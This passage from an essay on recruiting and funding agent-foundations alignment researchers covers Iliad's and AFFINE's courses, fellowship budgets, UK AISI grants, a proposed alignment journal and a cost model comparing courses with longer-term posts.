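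The students Iliad accepts are also well below Wentworth's level. Its first month-long course, the Iliad Intensive, ran in London in April 2026 and took 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad told a reader who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough for the April course, but that the standard might rise. Iliad's three-month research fellowship is more selective. In the comments on Iliad's *Announcing*, the organizers say they want the sort of people who would have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or be working on one, but don't require the degree.

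People with doctorates respond to advertisements for this kind of work. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports 298 sign-ups for a five-week attempt at the hard part of alignment, about half from people with doctorates. Only about 15 people took part. The programme started two weeks late, largely because the organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and turned out to be the only team member who could give it. Signing up takes almost no effort, so the number of sign-ups overstates how many would have changed careers. Even so, the programme had enough applicants and failed because it had too few people able to judge and guide them.

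### Teaching newcomers and introducing them to researchers

From 28 April to 28 May 2026, AFFINE held a seminar on the hardest parts of alignment for thirty participants in a chateau at Hostačov, near Prague. It covered board and lodging and had some money for travel. According to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the organizers particularly wanted people who had not yet studied the problem in depth, and thought love of truth and quick learning mattered far more than knowledge of mathematics or AI. The seminar could therefore admit people who would fail Dovetail's entry requirements, as well as people who had never met a researcher.

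AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposes a program with a budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 a participant, which a private funder covered. The organizers said in advance that they didn't expect it to produce promising new research. Several researchers supported the proposal in the comments. Lucius Bushnaq wrote that when he talked to MATS graduates, he often got the sense that they hadn't even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard.

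There are too few good mentors to give every newcomer one, so the participants mostly taught one another. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others could ask them for a session. The organizers also hoped that teaching a topic would help people understand it better. Nineteen mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice. Only two of them, Demski and Kosoy, were from the narrow group of fifteen.

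According to AFFINE's retrospective, the organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it. They tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and produce that. The organizers eventually told them that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything on which they could make significant headway in a month. The organizers believe this worked, citing the number of whiteboards people filled when they might have been writing papers.

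A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar, and would consider asking more than ten for a small favour such as reviewing a post. The organizers described these numbers as really good, but also wrote that the numbers don't matter.

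The ratings are weak evidence that the seminar taught people to do research, because people tend to rate a month in a chateau with congenial company highly. The figure of 7.3 contacts is more useful. Someone who arrived knowing nobody would have left with several people to ask for comments or an introduction, which people shut out by the personal-contacts filter lack. After a month, it was too soon to know how many of the thirty would stay in theory. Some never intended to, because they worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication. The organizers first saw this as a flaw, but these participants told them that the seminar had been much more useful than events about governance, and the organizers now plan to invite such people deliberately.

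The organizers of AFFINE's first seminar were open about their mistakes. They plan to state the purpose clearly from the start, begin with the hard problems, give each participant a mentor, and schedule less. In a later funding request, AFFINE says a second seminar is due in January and the organizers are talking to PIBBSS about working together. Three of the organizers were asking for two months of minimum wage to prepare.

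Johannes Mayer doubted the original proposal because he saw no model in it of how to make people good at alignment research. When he tried to teach it himself, he couldn't get people to seriously attempt the hard problems. They avoided them by studying linear algebra or reading Kosoy's work, because the next step there was always clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, answered that people need to know the existing ideas to see which approaches predictably fail. He promised to work on research skills too, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer later became one of the seminar's mentors.

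Richard Ngo, another eventual mentor, worried about the selection criteria. The organizers wanted decent team players who would care about saving the world if they thought it was in danger. Ngo thought the first condition might exclude some of the most interesting candidates, and the second might favour people whose motives make them worse at open-ended theory. An organizer replied that they wanted to keep out only recklessly disruptive people, and that the seminar needed an atmosphere in which nearly everyone took the danger seriously. These criteria may well be right for thirty people sharing a house, but they still filter applicants on traits that have little to do with mathematics.

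People attending AFFINE's month-long program in person couldn't also hold even a part-time job. A parent of three young children commented on the announcement that they could have moved the family near Prague and worked full days, but couldn't live on site for four weeks. After an influx of applications, AFFINE opened an online version. It was less intensive and had no mentored projects, so remote participants got much of the reading and conversation but had less chance to have a researcher watch them work.

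One applicant rejected from AFFINE's seminar commented on the public call that they suspected it was because they hadn't promised in advance to stay for eleven more months at more than full-time hours. The organizers hoped to follow the seminar with a year-long fellowship for about ten people, but the call made it optional and dependent on funding. The applicant's explanation is only a guess, since they also mentioned not sending a CV and had no safety experience beyond reading about it. Still, organizers looking for future fellows might understandably prefer people who could give up a year, which would favour applicants with savings and no dependants.

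### Paying people for a year or more

Most of the new funding still covers only short periods. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) advertised six weeks in London or online for $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Its successors are the Iliad Intensive, which gives students $5,000, and the Iliad Fellowship, which lasts three months and pays $6,000 a month towards travel and housing. Someone who gets into both receives $23,000 over four months. Iliad (2026) added three fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, all starting before the end of 2026. These terms are generous for four months, but a newcomer who needs two years would still have to find money for the other twenty months.

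AFFINE's proposed fellowship is the clearest example of a longer alternative. The full version would cost $1,616,120, including the seminar. About $1.44 million of that would fund the remaining eleven months, or $144,000 for each of ten fellows, including running costs. An additional $60,000 would pay for a minimal version, in which about three to seven fellows would live on very small stipends at CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool for people working on such problems. One organizer conceded that this version would probably miss many of the best applicants. It would also still select for people who could live on very little money.

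The organizers estimated that the seminar alone would achieve 44% of the project's full value, the minimal fellowship 70% and the full one 100%. By this estimate, the first $60,000 spent on keeping people longer adds almost as much value as the next $1.4 million. A commenter found this hard to understand, and the organizer admitted that the figures overestimate what they could do on a tight budget. The figures are guesses by the people asking for money, but Benson-Tilsen also recommended paying for at least the minimal fellowship, because learning to approach alignment probably takes several years and much of a month's teaching might otherwise be wasted. Another commenter, Paul Rapoport, liked the month but feared that a year could exhaust or disengage people unless the organizers ran it extremely well.

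Public funders can pay for much longer work. In the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The average grant was roughly £450,000, enough to pay one researcher for about seven years at Dovetail's 2026 rate. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Evidently, many people with university posts will work on alignment if someone pays for it, and a university post removes the need for savings. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but it expects to offer further academic grants.

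The largest recent grant went to Resolution, a new non-profit formerly called Sequent, which describes its plans in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It is hiring theorists and offers pay well above what non-profits and universities normally give. At Dovetail's rate, $160 million would employ the whole narrow group of fifteen for more than a century. However, the founding team Resolution names includes none of the fifteen and comes mainly from UK AISI and Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. A mathematician who wants a stable job in alignment theory now has an obvious place to apply, but might end up working on trained neural networks.

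### Making the work easier to judge

Of the proposals, explainers require the least from readers, but they take a lot of work to write. About fifteen researchers produced the teaching materials for Iliad's April course, and Iliad then put them online for anyone to use. One of the course's twenty days covered agent foundations, and four others covered related subjects such as world models and idealized agency. The organizer of the failed five-week programme expected a high-level guide to each research area to be fairly easy to write, but it required a lot of reading and new mathematics, even for more technical colleagues, and delayed the start. The organizer planned to begin with a reading list next time.

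Formal papers could help people who need publications to keep a university post. *An alignment journal features and policies* points out that workshops don't provide formal publications, and that work posted on forums often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular. In the first attempt to fill this gap, the editors of the ILIAD conference's proceedings took more than eight months to publish nine papers, partly because they assigned reviewers at random and often outside their expertise. For the second issue they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one. At the lower rate, two reviews for each of 25 submissions would cost $10,000, much less than employing one researcher for a year.

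Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel are setting up a permanent journal, which they introduced in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They want papers on the theory of agents, among other foundational subjects, and will pay reviewers. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a short guide explaining who the paper is for and what its limits are. The guide could be very useful to a funder who can't follow the proofs. MacKinlay and Riedel hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission. They acknowledge that the journal could waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck where people chase status.

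The proposed journal might also leave out the work that is hardest to judge. One commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy that isn't clear even to its author but aims at what matters most. The reply was that appearing even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a mathematical field, and that the journal would need an editor able to judge such work. The commenter accepted that the essays they had in mind probably couldn't appear in a journal. The journal would therefore help researchers who have a theorem much more than those still looking for the right definition.

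An open research call helps at an earlier stage, when an outsider needs to find a question. In its learning theory agenda, UK AISI separates problems with an existing literature from questions on which it knows of no prior work, and suggests what to read. One of the new questions concerns agents that can run computations internally. The task is to find a procedure that learns the unknown program governing those computations from few queries, and to prove how well the procedure performs. A mathematician can start on this without knowing anyone in Berkeley, but someone who understands the subject has to formulate the problem first.

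### More entrants or longer stays

Little's law allows a comparison between courses and posts. It gives the size of a field as entrants per year times average stay. If five people enter agent foundations each year and stay for three years on average, the field has fifteen people. If everyone also stays at least a year and spends the first year learning, five are learners and ten do useful research.

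A funder could either run a yearly course like AFFINE, for $180,000, or pay people who would otherwise leave. Everyone added or kept needs an income, so in all three cases below the funder pays each of them Dovetail's 2026 rate of £62,400, or $78,000 at $1.25 to the pound. In two of the cases, the course brings in two people a year who would not otherwise have entered. In the third, there is no course, and two of the usual five entrants each year get a post that keeps them in the field two years longer.

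| Change | People added | Of these, past their first year | Yearly cost | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course adds two entrants, who stay one year | 2 | 0 | $336,000 | $168,000 |
| Course adds two entrants, who stay three years | 6 | 4 | $648,000 | $108,000 |
| Two usual entrants stay two years longer | 4 | 4 | $312,000 | $78,000 |

The course moves the headcount more if its recruits stay as long as everyone else, adding six people where the posts add four. But it costs twice as much and adds no more experienced researchers. If its recruits leave after a year, it adds only learners. In general, with n extra entrants a year who stay s years, each person the course adds costs

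$78,000 + $180,000 / (n × s).

The second term is the cost of finding and teaching them, which shrinks quickly when a course works well. If ten of the thirty participants entered the field and stayed for three years, each would cost $84,000 a year, and the field would triple in size. Nobody knows whether the number for AFFINE is ten, two or zero, so counting how many of the thirty are in the field after a year or two would be more informative than their ratings.

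A funder could avoid the $78,000 by letting the new recruits live on their savings. The course would then look very cheap, but only people with savings could stay. Posts, in turn, keep only people who would otherwise leave for lack of money. They would not have kept Kwa, who wanted better feedback, or Benson-Tilsen, who concluded that the problem was too hard. Once everyone who wants to stay has a post, the field can grow only through new entrants. With grants as short as they are now, that point seems far off, so a funder choosing between the course and posts should probably pay for posts first.

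### The case against widening

Some people think the field should not grow, or at least not this way, partly because they fear that a wider intake will bring in weaker researchers. Iliad accepted 40% of its April applicants, a far larger share than MATS does now. But MATS accepted almost as large a share in 2022, so a high acceptance rate may only mean that a programme is new. Weaker recruits would lower the average quality of the field's researchers without reducing what the best ones achieve, unless they take up the best researchers' time.

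Letting more people in would probably take time away from research, because experienced researchers have to teach the newcomers. Suppose a researcher spends one day a week for a year on one newcomer, which takes up a fifth of a year's research time. If a successful newcomer then does two years of equally good work, one newcomer in ten must succeed to make up for the lost research. If the newcomer's work is worth half as much, one in five must succeed. Judging by these invented numbers, mentoring is probably worthwhile for a small, well-chosen group but may not be for a large, unselected one. AFFINE's peer teaching takes less of the mentors' time, but it also lets beginners pass on one another's mistakes.

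Growth in agent foundations could also come at the expense of other safety work. If fifteen people moved over from McAleese's 604, the narrow field would double and the rest of technical safety would shrink by about 2.5%. That seems worthwhile if the movers are average, but not if they include the few people who know how to run a large laboratory's safety tests. Sandy Tanwisuth, commenting on the AFFINE proposal, thought the empirical route essential but wanted a separate one for exploratory work, because the measurement pressures of existing programmes had hurt their own research. Researchers in that position have less to lose by moving to agent foundations.

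A more serious objection is that there may not be enough time. Iliad added fellowships because it expected short timelines and thought people should join as soon as possible, but short timelines can also be a reason not to add them. Someone who starts in January 2027 and needs two years of preparation can begin research in 2029. They would have one year to contribute if powerful AI arrived at the start of 2030, and eleven if it arrived in 2040. A physicist who needed only six months of preparation would have two and a half years before the start of 2030. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have a reason to prefer Wentworth's recruits to students, and those who expect it very soon have a reason not to recruit theorists at all, unless they also expect a halt.

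AI systems may also do much of the research. Resolution is betting on what it calls semi-automated alignment theory, although it is still hiring theorists for this work. AFFINE's organizers expect models to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems with a clear test, and they quote Demski's remark that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him. They conclude that progress will depend on people who can find the right questions, because people find it very hard to evaluate work they couldn't do themselves. The organizers have an interest in this conclusion because they run a seminar that tries to teach that skill, but Kearns and Roth reached similar views without such an interest, as did Africa. If these views are correct, a field that grows by adding people who can mainly prove theorems would be training them for the work AI is taking over first. Judgement about questions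 takes much longer to acquire, so automation strengthens the case for long-term posts more than for short courses.
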